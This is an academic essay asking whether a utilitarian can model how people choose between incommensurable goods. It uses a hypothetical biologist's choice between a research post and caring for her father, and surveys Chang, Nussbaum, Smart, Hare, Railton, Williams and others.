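# Can a Utilitarian Explain How We Choose Between Competing Goods?

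## What the question asks and what a good answer must explain

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that does the most good, where good means the well-being of everyone the act affects. Everyday choices pose a difficulty for this view, because the goods people must choose between often seem too different to measure against each other, such as money and free time, or a vocation and a family. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can add up such goods, whether a utilitarian needs to, and whether a utilitarian theory could describe how people decide.

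Nadia, a hypothetical biologist, must choose between two job offers within two weeks. Option A is a research post in a distant city, where she would work full time on the problem that drew her into science. Option B is a teaching post in the town where she grew up, near her oldest friends and her ageing father, who lives alone. The pay is about the same. Her choice also affects other people, including her father, the students she would teach, the patients who might one day benefit from the research, and whoever gets the post she turns down. A third option, A+, is the research post with slightly higher pay. Nadia would immediately choose A+ over A. She is much less sure that A+ is better than B, and we can use that doubt to test whether A and B are equally good.

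A consequentialist judges these options by their outcomes. On the usual version, taking A is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. On a weaker version, taking A is right if no alternative has a better outcome. The versions agree whenever one outcome is best or several tie for best. They differ if neither of Nadia's outcomes is better and the two are not equally good. In that case, both posts meet the weaker condition but neither meets the usual one.

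Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism in which the goodness of an outcome is the total well-being of everyone affected, with each person counted equally. Nadia's father gets no extra weight for being her father, and Nadia gets none for being the one who chooses. The number of people who gain does not matter in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry therefore calls the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misleading, since a heavy loss to a few people can outweigh a small gain to many. The same entry splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One of them is hedonism, the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A utilitarian in the broader sense defined above can reject hedonism and hold instead that Nadia's well-being consists in getting what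 she wants, or in several things such as achievement, friendship and love.

### Comparing goods that have no common unit

Absorbing work and closeness to a parent are plausible examples of incommensurable goods, which have no common unit of measurement. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains the idea through two kinds of scale. A yardstick has a true zero, so it can show that one stick is twice as long as another. A Fahrenheit thermometer has a unit but no meaningful zero, so it measures differences in temperature but not ratios, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Two goods are incommensurable if no scale of either kind covers them both. Nobody could then say that a year of research is worth one and a half times as much as a year of Sunday lunches with a parent, or twenty units more. Chang also separates the weak claim that no single unit measures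 all goods from the strong claim that no two goods share a unit. The weak claim still allows a unit for the particular goods Nadia is choosing between, while the strong claim rules it out.

Nadia may be able to rank her options even without a common unit for measuring them. Suppose the teaching post came with such long hours that she would see her father one evening a year and her friends hardly ever. The research post would then be plainly better for her, and we could see this without a unit for research and family life. Chang's *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on the subject, gives a parallel case. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter, although composing and painting call on different gifts. People can put things in order, as on a list of priorities, without measuring the gaps between them. They can also measure the gaps roughly.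 Chang reports Derek Parfit's suggestion that two poets can be compared more precisely than a poet and a historian, which leaves the second comparison rough but still possible.

Philosophers dispute how far this helps the utilitarian. John Finnis, David Wiggins and Michael Stocker, who all contributed to the 1997 collection, argue that without a common unit we must abandon the instruction to pursue the greatest amount of value. Chang replies that consequentialists and utilitarians need options to be comparable but don't need precise units. This reply works better for consequentialism in general than for utilitarianism. A consequentialist needs only some ranking of outcomes, but a utilitarian ranks them by a total, which requires amounts that can be added. If Nadia would be better off under A and her father under B, a utilitarian can't add up the benefits without knowing, at least roughly,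 how much better off each of them would be. So a utilitarian can accept that research and family closeness have no common unit as goods, but still needs some idea of how much each adds to a life.

Ranking may nevertheless fail in Nadia's actual case. Her options are unranked if neither is better and they are not equally good. They are incomparable if, in addition, no positive comparison holds between them. "Better than" and "as good as" are positive comparisons because each describes how two things relate. "Not better than" is negative because it is true of things whether they are worse, equal or unranked. If better, worse and equally good are the only positive comparisons, then all unranked options are incomparable. Chang believes in a fourth, parity, so on her view A and B could be unranked but still comparable.

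Writers use "incommensurable" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry applies it to options that are unranked, whether or not they are also incomparable. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, stipulates a similar use, while Joseph Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. An author who calls Nadia's options incommensurable may therefore be making a modest claim about units or a much more damaging one about whether either post could be the best.

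Each of these relations holds in some respect, which Chang calls the covering value. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, and cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, but it makes no sense to call one thing better than another without a respect in which it is better. For Nadia, A is better for doing research and B is better for seeing her father. She gets stuck when she compares them by a wider covering value, perhaps goodness as a life for her, to which research, friendship and family all contribute. The utilitarian's covering value is wider still, because it includes the well-being of everyone affected. A utilitarian could therefore rank A above B even if B would give Nadia a better life.

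People who are stuck often change the covering value without noticing. In Chang's example, someone who cannot tell whether a Hitchcock thriller or a concert of Bach played on wine glasses would be more enjoyable may instead pick the more novel evening. Nadia could likewise decide on salary alone, or on what her father would advise. Her decision might be sensible, but it would not be evidence that A and B were comparable in the respect she started with.

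### Choice as measurement

Critics of utilitarianism often have in mind the view that choosing well is a kind of measuring. Martha Nussbaum (1995), in *The Discernment of Perception*, divides this view into separate claims. She opposes it and defends an Aristotelian account on which people choose among many different goods by attending to what is distinctive about each. Metricity is the claim that in each situation of choice, all the options share some one value, differing only in quantity, by which a rational chooser weighs them. Singleness is the claim that the same measure serves in every situation. Consequentialism, which she defines more narrowly than the definition above, is the claim that acts have no value in themselves and matter only as means to good consequences. The remaining claim is about what the single value is, and pleasure is the best-known candidate. Maximization, the idea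 that rational choice aims at the greatest quantity of the value, follows from her Consequentialism together with Metricity, so it is not an extra premise. Nussbaum allows that a person can hold some of these claims and reject others.

A utilitarian has to accept only some of these claims, and mostly in a weaker form. Singleness holds in one sense, because the utilitarian applies the same covering value to Nadia's jobs as to a hospital budget, but that value can have many ingredients. The definition of utilitarianism doesn't require well-being to be one uniform thing that each job supplies in some amount, so Metricity in its full form is optional, provided that people can compare amounts of well-being closely enough for a total to make sense. Nussbaum's Consequentialism is optional too. If eating supper with her father is itself part of what makes Nadia's life go well, the supper belongs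 to the outcome, and a utilitarian can value it for its own sake while still judging her decision by its outcome. Maximization is harder to give up, because even on the weaker version of consequentialism, Nadia acts wrongly if she takes one post when another available option would have a better outcome.

Nussbaum's argument against Metricity challenges this position. She imagines using a single measure to choose between playing a musical instrument and helping a friend. She argues that valuing either one by what it contributes to the other neglects the one being valued, and that valuing both by some further thing, such as pleasure or efficiency, neglects both. A utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure is good faces this objection directly, and has to say that the distinctive character of research or of a father's company matters only through the pleasure it brings. A utilitarian who counts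 research and closeness as ingredients of well-being can answer that well-being is not some further thing set beside them, but must then explain how such different ingredients combine into one comparison. Pleasure was attractive largely because it seemed to make that explanation unnecessary.

### What a model of deliberation could be

Metricity includes the claim that Nadia, if she is rational, weighs her options by the common measure. A person could deny this claim about her thinking and still hold that total well-being settles which post she ought to take. The phrase "a model of deliberation" can mean a standard for judging choices, a method for making them, or a description of what people do and undergo while they choose. Philosophers call a standard like the utilitarian one a "criterion of rightness", meaning what makes an act right whether or not anyone thinks of it when acting. They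 use "decision procedure" for a method of reaching a choice. The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, draws much the same distinctions for research on decisions. His normative models are standards of evaluation, his prescriptive models are designs for improving choices, and his descriptive models are psychological theories of how people choose.

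Baron gives reasons for keeping these apart, and they apply to Nadia. If theorists derived the standard from observing what people do, on the assumption that people are rational, whatever Nadia picked would tend to count as right, and there would be nothing to advise her about. If they instead gave her the standard as a method, she would use up her two weeks estimating the effects of each post on everyone for decades to come. The lost time and sleep would reduce well-being, so by the utilitarian's own standard she might do better not to try. Designing a method without knowing how people already choose risks changing something that already works. Baron's example is a family of creativity programmes designed to cure a lack of divergent thinking, although the evidence indicated that this lack was not a common problem.

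People can still use a shortened form of the standard as a method. Baron recommends asking which option has the best outcome on the whole, considering the effects on everyone, and observes that this question is often easy to answer. It would be easy for Nadia if her father were about to need daily care that nobody else could give. As things are, she would have to make the same comparison she could not make before.

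### Four tests for a utilitarian model

A utilitarian model of Nadia's choice must pass one test as a standard, another as a method, and two more as a description. The description needs two tests because what people do and what they go through require different evidence.

As a standard, the model should recommend defensible choices. At a minimum, it should never recommend A when A+ is available on the same terms, since A+ is better in one respect and worse in none. Beyond that, people's moral views diverge, so whether a choice is defensible is a matter of judgement. But almost anyone would reject a model that recommended that Nadia leave a father in desperate need for slightly better pay.

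People should also be able to use the model with the time and knowledge they have. Nadia does not know how long her father will stay well or whether the research will succeed, and she has no instrument for measuring anyone's well-being. A criterion of rightness can be correct even if she cannot apply it, but its defender must then give her another method for deciding and a reason to think that this method tends to lead to right choices.

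The model fits how people choose if it matches what they pick, what they refuse to trade, and whether a small improvement, such as the extra pay in A+, changes their minds. A mismatch is evidence against the model as a description, but not by itself against the standard, because people can choose badly.

The last test is whether the model fits the experience of deliberating. Two people might accept the same post, one after a glance at the salary and the other after two weeks of worry, and a model could predict both acceptances without explaining the worry. Nadia's choice stays hard after she has found out everything she can, and she expects to miss what she gives up even if she comes to believe she chose well. A utilitarian may say that these reactions are mistaken or that they respond to something real in her situation. The first view is hard to defend if careful, well-informed people keep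 having these reactions.

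## Deciding whether utilitarianism is a test of actions or a way of thinking

Anyone building a utilitarian model of Nadia's choice must first decide whether utilitarianism is only a standard for which post would be right (a criterion of rightness) or also a method she should use to choose (a decision procedure). Several well-known objections to utilitarianism assume that it is a decision procedure, so many utilitarians have distinguished the two.

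The criterion comes in two forms, because nobody can be sure how either post would turn out. J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism in Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*, uses "right" for the act that actually produces the best results and "rational" for the act a person should choose on the evidence available. To find the rational act, a person multiplies the goodness of each possible result of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and compares the totals for different acts. A small chance of a great benefit can then outweigh a large chance of a small one. If Nadia takes the research post on good evidence and the project fails for reasons nobody could have foreseen, she may have acted rationally but done the wrong thing.

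### Reasons for separating the standard from the method

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, described a way of adding up the pleasures and pains an act would cause, counting features such as intensity and duration. In the same chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he said he did not expect anyone to go through the whole process before every moral judgment. He still meant people to reason this way, but allowed them to do it roughly. He thought they should keep the full process in view, and that the closer they came to it, the more exact their judgments would be. Following him, Nadia would think about each person her choice affects and guess roughly what they would gain or lose, without trying to calculate an exact sum.

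John Stuart Mill gave rules a larger place. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he answered critics who complained that there is no time before acting to work out the effects on general happiness. He replied that people had had the whole past of the human species to learn what various kinds of act tend to do, and could rely on that knowledge as sailors rely on astronomical tables calculated before they go to sea. Mill called the resulting rules secondary principles, because their justification lies in the first principle, utility. Nadia would think about rules such as caring for parents in old age, keeping her word to employers and putting a rare training to use. But Mill added that people have to appeal to the first principle when secondary principles conflict, as Nadia's do, so she would still have to think about utility.

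Smart also allows rules of thumb. A man who sees someone drowning should jump in without wondering whether the person is a dangerous criminal. Rules can also correct for bias. Smart imagines a man who is choosing between two jobs and has informally promised to take the one with lower pay. He may underestimate the harm of breaking the promise and overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job, so he may do better to follow the rule of keeping promises. If Nadia had half-promised to take the teaching post, she would have the same reason to distrust an estimate that favoured research. But Smart keeps rules for occasions when people act from habit or have no time. When they stop to deliberate, he wants them to use the utilitarian criterion itself. G. E. Moore had argued on utilitarian grounds that nobody should ever apply that criterion to a particular case, and Smart thought that Moore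 exaggerated both the usefulness of rules and the strength of bias.

The philosopher R. Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, fully separates what makes acts right from how people should decide, and argues that critics of utilitarianism had confused the two. Some critics said that anyone who stopped to compare the benefits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning person would in effect have chosen not to rescue them. Others said that calculating is itself an act, so a utilitarian must calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government asks people to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that most people will comply, so he can heat his own room to 70°F without harming the war effort. But if everyone reasoned that way, the country would lose the war.

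Bales replies that such arguments, even if they succeed, only discredit the procedure of estimating and comparing consequences. It could still be true that acts are right because they do the most good. He compares a person in a burning building who stops to calculate the force of a fall before jumping, and burns to death. Nobody concludes that Newton's laws are false or useless. A true account of rightness would at least tell people what to look for, and they could judge a rule by whether accepting it leads to more right acts. (Counting right acts is not quite enough, since one serious mistake can outweigh many small successes.)

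Bales would have Nadia use whatever method has worked in similar situations. She might ask people who left ageing parents for distant jobs, and people who stayed, how things turned out. He admits he does not know how to identify the best act in every case. His argument therefore defends the criterion against objections to a bad method but does not supply a good one, and a model based on that argument alone would fail the test of being usable.

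### Thinking on two levels

R. M. Hare tried to supply the method in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished an intuitive level, at which people follow fairly simple principles that upbringing has made second nature, from a critical level, at which they consider the facts and everyone's preferences impartially, without relying on moral intuitions. He imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could think critically about everything, and a "prole" who could think only intuitively. Real people have something of both. Hare wanted them to choose good principles by thinking critically in calm moments, and then mostly follow them, because people under pressure are quick to find exceptions that suit them.

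Hare also uses critical thinking to settle conflicts between principles. In one of his examples, a father has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river at Oxford when a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. The father believes in keeping promises and in being good to friends, and he cannot do both. Hare thought intuition could not settle such a case, because the conflict is between intuitions. The father has to think critically about what each choice would mean for everyone involved.

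Nadia has the same problem on a larger scale. The principle of caring for her father favours B, while that of using her training where it helps most may favour A. On Hare's theory she would have to imagine each post from the position of her father, her students and the future patients, and give their preferences the same weight as her own. With two levels of thinking, she could avoid this work when deciding whether to phone her father tonight, but not when deciding where to live.

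### Acting from love

Nadia may want to live near her father simply because she loves him, without following a rule or making a calculation. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) examines whether a consequentialist can act from such a motive. He begins with a husband, John, whose friend praises the care he takes of his wife, Anne. John replies that people should help where they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to hear this because, although John has real affection for her, he describes her mainly as the person he can help most efficiently.

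Railton contrasts him with Juan, who says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. Juan gives a more general defence only when a friend asks about needier people. He says that the world is better for having close relationships, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was in greatest need. Juan can defend his marriage on moral grounds, although they are not his usual motive.

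Railton defines subjective consequentialism as the view that whenever people face a choice, they should try to work out which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it would in fact most promote the good, whatever thinking led to it. A sophisticated consequentialist is always committed to living in the way that does the most good, but not to any one way of making decisions. Juan may be such a person, since he acts from love but would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

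Railton's example of a tennis player suggests that someone can hold such a commitment without constantly thinking about it. The player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. On a professional's advice, he learns to care about the game for its own sake, and he plays better. He still wants to win, and he would have dropped the new approach if it had failed, but he does not have to hide this from himself or dwell on it during a match.

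If Nadia were a sophisticated consequentialist, she would think about her father's evenings alone, the experiments she wants to run and the friends she would see, rather than how much a Sunday lunch adds to the world's well-being. Her commitment to consequentialism would affect her thinking only when something called for it, such as learning that her constant visits had led her father to give up his own friends. She would then visit less, and love would also give her a reason to do so.

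An act done out of love can also fail the criterion. Juan and Linda live in different cities and usually meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, and Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt, and that Juan knows this. The trip is then wrong. But if Juan were the kind of person who would stay at home and send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda. He might also have become more cynical and self-centred, and done less good over his life. So the best character Juan could have would sometimes lead him to do wrong knowingly. Railton adds that calling an act wrong does not settle whether to blame the person who did it.

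Some theorists avoid this odd result by changing the criterion. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams, 1976) discusses judging motives directly by their utility and suggests, as Railton reports, that people have a duty to do what the most useful kind of conscience would demand. By that standard, Juan's trip could be right. Rule-utilitarians similarly count an act as right because it follows a useful rule. Smart calls this "rule worship", since someone who values a rule for the happiness it produces has no reason to follow it when they know that breaking it would produce more. Railton keeps the original criterion and accepts that good people will sometimes fail to meet it.

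Writers use the word "indirect" for both approaches. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, applies "indirect utilitarianism" to views like Hare's and Railton's, which separate the decision procedure from the criterion. Bernard Williams, who wrote the critical half of the book with Smart, applies it to views that count some acts as right although other acts would have done more good. The difference matters if love leads Nadia to choose B when A would do more good. B would be wrong on Railton's view, even if her motive was the best one to have, but could be right on a view that changed the criterion.

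### Objections about motives

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argues that people need harmony between what moves them and what they value, and that modern ethical theories make this impossible. He uses "schizophrenia" loosely, for a split between motives and justifying reasons. In his best-known example, a patient recovering from a long illness thanks his friend Smith for crossing town to visit him. Smith protests that he only does what he thinks is his duty, or what will be best. The patient takes this for modesty until he realises that Smith means it. He wanted Smith to come out of friendship. If Smith had, the visit would have been better, but he would not have been acting on the reason that justified it in his theory.

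As with Nussbaum's objection to a single measure, the utilitarian can partly answer this by counting friendship as an ingredient of well-being. Someone who visits a friend for the friend's sake then has a motive that fits the theory. Railton says friends are not a means to some further value called friendship. *The Alienation Objection*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, describes a related answer called subsumption, in which a utilitarian's concern for particular people is part of a general concern for everyone. Nadia would then care about her father for his own sake, because caring about everyone includes caring about him.

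Subsumption does not explain why Nadia cares so much more about her father than about a stranger, since impartial concern would give the two equal weight. To explain the difference, a utilitarian has to say that strong attachments generally do good, which is not what Nadia has in mind when she thinks of him. Some of Stocker's split therefore remains, but it need not be harmful. A nurse may have chosen the profession because it does much good, yet think only of the patient while holding his hand. If asked about her career, she could give the general reason, and neither thought would undermine the other.

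Williams made a sharper objection in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Some philosophers would justify saving her by showing that morality permits it in such situations. Williams answered that the man would then have "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped he would be motivated simply by the thought that she was his wife. The objection applies to any theory that requires the man to consult an impartial principle, not only to utilitarianism.

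Railton's agent can avoid the extra thought. He dives in because it is his wife, without thinking of his wider commitment at that moment. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that the problem remains even without the thought. In their view, whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions under which a person would keep it up or end it. Someone prepared to end a friendship whenever that would do more good has a different kind of relationship, whatever he thinks about from day to day.

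Most relationships have conditions. A person might leave a friend who turned out to be cruel, and few people would say that the friendship had been false all along. Railton therefore asks critics to show that Juan's particular condition would destroy his marriage, and notes that people often value moral character in those they love. Whether a condition would destroy a relationship depends on how easily it would lead someone to leave. Nadia's father might respect her for being willing to move away if many lives depended on it, but he would probably feel differently if she would move for any slight gain in total well-being. A sophisticated consequentialist has good reason to develop the more stable kind of love, because people can't build close relationships if they keep reconsidering them. But whenever leaving would bring a slight gain, she would have to accept that staying was wrong.

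### Integrity and the choice of a career

Williams's objection about integrity comes even closer to Nadia's case, since his main example is a job offer. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. George's family needs the money, and his acceptance would slow the research, so a utilitarian seems bound to tell him to take the job.

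Williams thinks this answer is wrong. Some of a person's projects are what he calls commitments, which the person takes seriously as what their life is about. A utilitarian has to count George's opposition to these weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and expect him to give it up when other people's projects make the total come out differently. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity because it separates his actions from his convictions.

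Utilitarians may reply that they have already counted how miserable George would be in the laboratory. Williams anticipates this reply. George feels bad about the job because he thinks it would be wrong to take it. Once he treats the feeling as a mere discomfort to be counted, he has stopped treating it as a judgment about what to do.

Nadia could face a milder version of this. Suppose another biologist, just as able, would take the research post if she turned it down, while the school would struggle to find anyone else. The research would go much the same without her, so she would add little to it by taking the post. A utilitarian would tell her to give little weight to the work that drew her into science, apart from what it adds to her own life.

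Separating the criterion from the procedure answers part of this objection. A utilitarian can encourage people to form commitments and act on them without calculating the consequences, since people with commitments often live better and do more for others. Railton adds that people can benefit from questioning even their deepest projects, which they often form in youth under the influence of a particular family or class. Williams accepts that commitments sometimes have to give way. In his other example, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a visitor, Jim, agrees to shoot one of them, and Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He objects to reaching that answer by asking only the utilitarian's questions.

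But Williams also rejects the verdict that George should take the job, and a different method of deciding would not change that verdict. If taking the job has the better outcome, refusing it is wrong by the utilitarian criterion, even if George refuses because of his admirable character. A utilitarian can look for overlooked effects or accept the verdict. Someone who is certain that George should refuse, even after counting all the effects, has a reason to reject the criterion.

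### Whether the separation saves the model

Williams also argues that utilitarians cannot keep the criterion and the procedure apart. Utilitarians treat praise and blame as further acts, which they judge by their effects. Williams infers that they have little use for the question of which acts are right except when someone is deciding what to do. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, the person deciding should ask which act will have the best consequences, and would then be using the criterion as a procedure.

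The inference is too quick. People also need a standard when they choose which habits to develop, which rules to teach their children and what to learn from past choices. And asking which act meets the standard is not always the best way to decide. Railton mentions a timid employee who knows that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. He is more likely to do what is best if he just walks in and asks.

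Williams then considers an extreme case of the separation. If the best results came about only when nobody thought like a utilitarian, a utilitarian would have to want the whole way of thinking to disappear. Williams says that what remained would not be worth calling utilitarianism. Railton accepts an even more extreme case, in which a demon punishes humanity unless people reason as followers of Kant. A consequentialist would then have reason to convert everyone to Kant's ethics, and consequentialism could still be true.

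Railton is right that a standard can be correct even if believing in it does harm. But Williams's point matters for a model of deliberation, because in the demon's world utilitarianism would describe nobody's thinking and would be useless as a method. The more completely a utilitarian separates the standard from the method, the less the standard alone can explain about how people choose.

Nadia's case does not allow a complete separation. Her rules conflict, and so do her affections, because she loves both her work and her father. Mill, Hare and Smart would all have her compare the outcomes. Railton prescribes no method, but his agent still needs some way to choose between two loves. Nadia could follow whichever feeling was stronger that week, but she would have little reason to think this led to the better outcome.

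Smart describes a more modest comparison. A man wonders whether to move his family to a tropical country. He expects life there to be more pleasant unless the government changes, which is unlikely, or one of his children catches an epidemic disease, which is more likely. After weighing these points, he judges whether it is better on the whole to go or stay. Smart admits that this shows only that people believe they can weigh such things, and that utilitarians still need a sound theory of probability. Nadia could reason the same way, starting with her father's health and the prospects of the research, and letting her settled habits and attachments guide the rest of her life. The most plausible utilitarian model is therefore mixed. It saves her from constant calculation, but she must still compare outcomes when her rules and attachments conflict.

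### Separate goals and separate budgets

Nadia could avoid even this comparison by refusing to judge every choice by one standard. In 2019 Julia Wise, a writer in the effective altruism movement, proposed that people treat improving the world as one goal among several. Members of the movement look for the most effective ways to help others, but Wise's goals also include being a good spouse, enjoying time with her children and feeling connected to her friends. She makes pancakes for her children on Sunday morning and works on Monday morning, and she does not try to make either serve the other's purpose. If she gives to a fundraiser for a friend's sick uncle, the money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends. She keeps a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and compares charities for it strictly by their results.

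Wise later added that she had written the essay against one extreme, and worried that it might push people who gave little in the wrong direction. She did not want people in general to give more to friends' fundraisers or local arts groups, and would rather they put more into important and cost-effective work. She still wanted people to know whether they were acting for personal reasons or to improve the world.

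Her proposal fits a challenge that Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, put to utilitarians. They argue that we should not simply assume a rational person must make all personal decisions by one criterion. A person might have several values with no common measure and decide between them case by case, and utilitarians have to show what would be irrational about that.

It is hard to say how large each budget should be. Wise leaves people to decide how much they want to give to improving the world. A critic can object that consequentialist reasoning has no stopping point. A consequentialist may approve of an evening off because exhausted people do less good, but must still justify the evening by its effects. Suppose a meditation course could remove Nadia's need for friends and enable her to do much more good. A utilitarian would count the lost friendships as a real loss to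 her and her friends, but would still favour the course if others gained more. If Nadia refused because friendship matters to her apart from its contribution to the total, she would be relying on a value that the utilitarian sum does not include, and she could not use the sum to decide how much of her life to give to friendship.

Utilitarians can limit what morality demands of one person in practice. Railton argues that these demands depend on how bad the world is, what institutions exist and how much others do. Public disaster relief, for example, can do more than thousands of untrained volunteers who abandon their jobs to help. People also need bearable lives to keep helping. These limits would change with the facts, however, and a rich person in a world with many cheap ways to save lives might have to give far more than Wise suggests.

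Separate budgets are also harder to apply to Nadia's choice than to planning a weekend. She can make pancakes on Sunday and work on Monday, but she cannot live in both cities. She could choose the job that does the most for the world and spend her holidays with her father, or live in his town and give part of her salary to medical research. To pick between these plans, she would first have to decide how much each goal matters to her.

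## Working out which goods are at stake

Before Nadia can decide how much each goal matters, she has to know what her goals are. Suppose she draws two columns and writes "family" under the teaching post. The word could mean her father's company, his safety, relief from guilt, or a duty she would have even if he managed well alone. If she lists all four separately, she may count the same thing more than once, since much of her relief from guilt would come from knowing he is safe.

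Many critics of utilitarianism think that people do most of their deliberating while they draw up and interpret the list of goods at stake. Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, defends a version of Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, the view that human goods differ in kind, can conflict and sometimes have no common measure. This matched Bourke's experience on a student team that debated cases in practical ethics, which spent months working out which considerations were at stake in each case and kept finding several kinds of value. Bourke treats being able to explain a choice as a mark of reasoning, and argues that people can explain their choices just as well when the goods have no common measure. A utilitarian can agree that the list matters, but has to say what may go on it.

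### Three accounts of well-being

Utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. The main candidates are pleasure, satisfied preferences, and several basic components such as knowledge and friendship.

For a hedonist, the only goods at stake are pleasure and the absence of pain. Millgram (2009), in *What's the Use of Utility?*, suggests that utilitarians reached this view because they thought things matter because people have a stake in them, rather than the other way round, and so looked for the mental states that make up having a stake. Given the psychology of the time, nineteenth-century utilitarians settled on pleasure and pain, which they thought of as sensations. On this account, research and family matter only as sources of feeling. Nadia would ask how absorbed, bored, lonely or content she and everyone else would be under each post, and for how long. This protects her from double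 counting, because guilt and worry count only as unpleasant feelings. But if she takes the research post and her father, who is miserable, pretends on the phone to be happy, a hedonist can count his misery but cannot say that the deception makes Nadia's own life worse as long as she never finds out, though many people would say that she has lost something.

A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences can say so too. Nadia wants her father to be happy, and her belief that he is happy does not satisfy that desire. A mistaken proof would not satisfy her desire to solve her research problem either. The difficulty is that people want things for bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry describes a common remedy, "laundering", which keeps only the desires a person would still have if they were calm and knew the relevant facts. If Nadia wants the research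 post partly to work with a scientist who, unknown to her, has just retired, laundering removes that part of her desire. Some philosophers would also remove desires that are objectionable in themselves, but that requires a standard of value that does not come from what people want.

Laundering does not settle how much a desire should count. Sen and Williams separate the claim that something matters only if someone desires it from the claim that it matters in proportion to the desire. Both claims can be false. In their example, a person living under a harsh regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, which could still be valuable to them. If Nadia had grown up among people who thought that daughters should stay at home, she might want a research career only faintly, and the strength of her desire would be a poor guide to what the career could add to her life. Desires about other people's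 lives cause a different problem. If an uncle wanted Nadia to stay in town more strongly than she wanted anything for herself, a utilitarian who counts every desire by its strength would have to let his wish help decide where she lives.

On the remaining account, several things are good for a person in themselves, perhaps achievement, knowledge, friendship, love and pleasure. This comes closest to how Nadia would describe her choice. The research post offers more knowledge and achievement, while the teaching post offers more love and friendship, along with its own achievements. Being deceived about her father is a loss because it damages their relationship. Anyone who defends such a list must explain why these items belong on it, and whether knowledge would be good for Nadia even if she had no interest in it.

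The accounts can give different answers even when the facts are the same. Nadia might be more cheerful in her home town and yet always wish, more than anything, that she had worked on the problem. B would then be better for her if well-being consists in pleasure, but A would be better if it consists in satisfied preferences. She therefore can't wait until after the weighing to decide which account to use.

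### Consequentialists with more than one basic good

Philosophers call a theory of the good "monist" if it recognises one basic good and "pluralist" if it recognises several. Consequentialists can hold either kind of theory, although people often assume they must be monists, because judging acts by their outcomes does not settle how many things make outcomes good. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), judged acts by their results but denied that pleasure was the only good. He thought the greatest goods we know of are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. Hastings Rashdall, in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), defended what he called "ideal utilitarianism", which counts virtue and intellectual activity as good in themselves alongside pleasure. He believed people could still compare these goods and aim at the most good on the whole.

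Moore's pluralism takes him outside utilitarianism as defined here. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one filthy, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Its beauty would add to nobody's well-being, so a utilitarian cannot count it, though other consequentialists can. Rashdall located all value in conscious life, so a utilitarian could more easily adopt his goods as components of well-being. Utilitarianism itself can also be read as pluralist. Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, argues that the theory is more credible with several kinds of utility, much as Mill ranked some pleasures above others in quality.

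Moore also warned against valuing each good separately and adding up the results, because he held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Nadia might make a discovery in the distant city and see her father twice a year, or make a smaller one at home and explain it to him that evening. Explaining it to him could be worth more than the discovery and the evening valued separately. If so, adding up separate values would mislead her, and she would do better to compare whole lives.

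A monist may object that the pluralist has no principle for deciding which goods to list, but the monist also has to defend the claims that pleasure is good and that nothing else is. Pluralism does make comparison harder, since one outcome can contain more love but less knowledge than another.

### Deliberation about vague ends

All three accounts can suggest that Nadia's aims are fixed and that she only has to find out which post serves them better. Some philosophers think this leaves out the main part of deliberation. Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962 that deliberation is about ends, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* credits him with the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Reasoning about means would then be ordinary reasoning about facts. For example, if Nadia has decided to be home by Friday evening, she can check the timetable to find out which train to catch.

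Kolnai's claim seems less extreme given how vague most ends are. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) finds in Aristotle two ways for something to serve an end. It can cause the end, as a cloak keeps a person warm or a drug relieves pain. In these cases the person knows what they want and looks for something that will bring it about. It can also be part of what achieving the end consists in. Nadia's Sunday lunch with her father is part of being close to him, rather than a cause of closeness in the way a drug causes relief. In one of Wiggins's own examples, someone who wants a satisfying profession mainly has to work out what would count as one.

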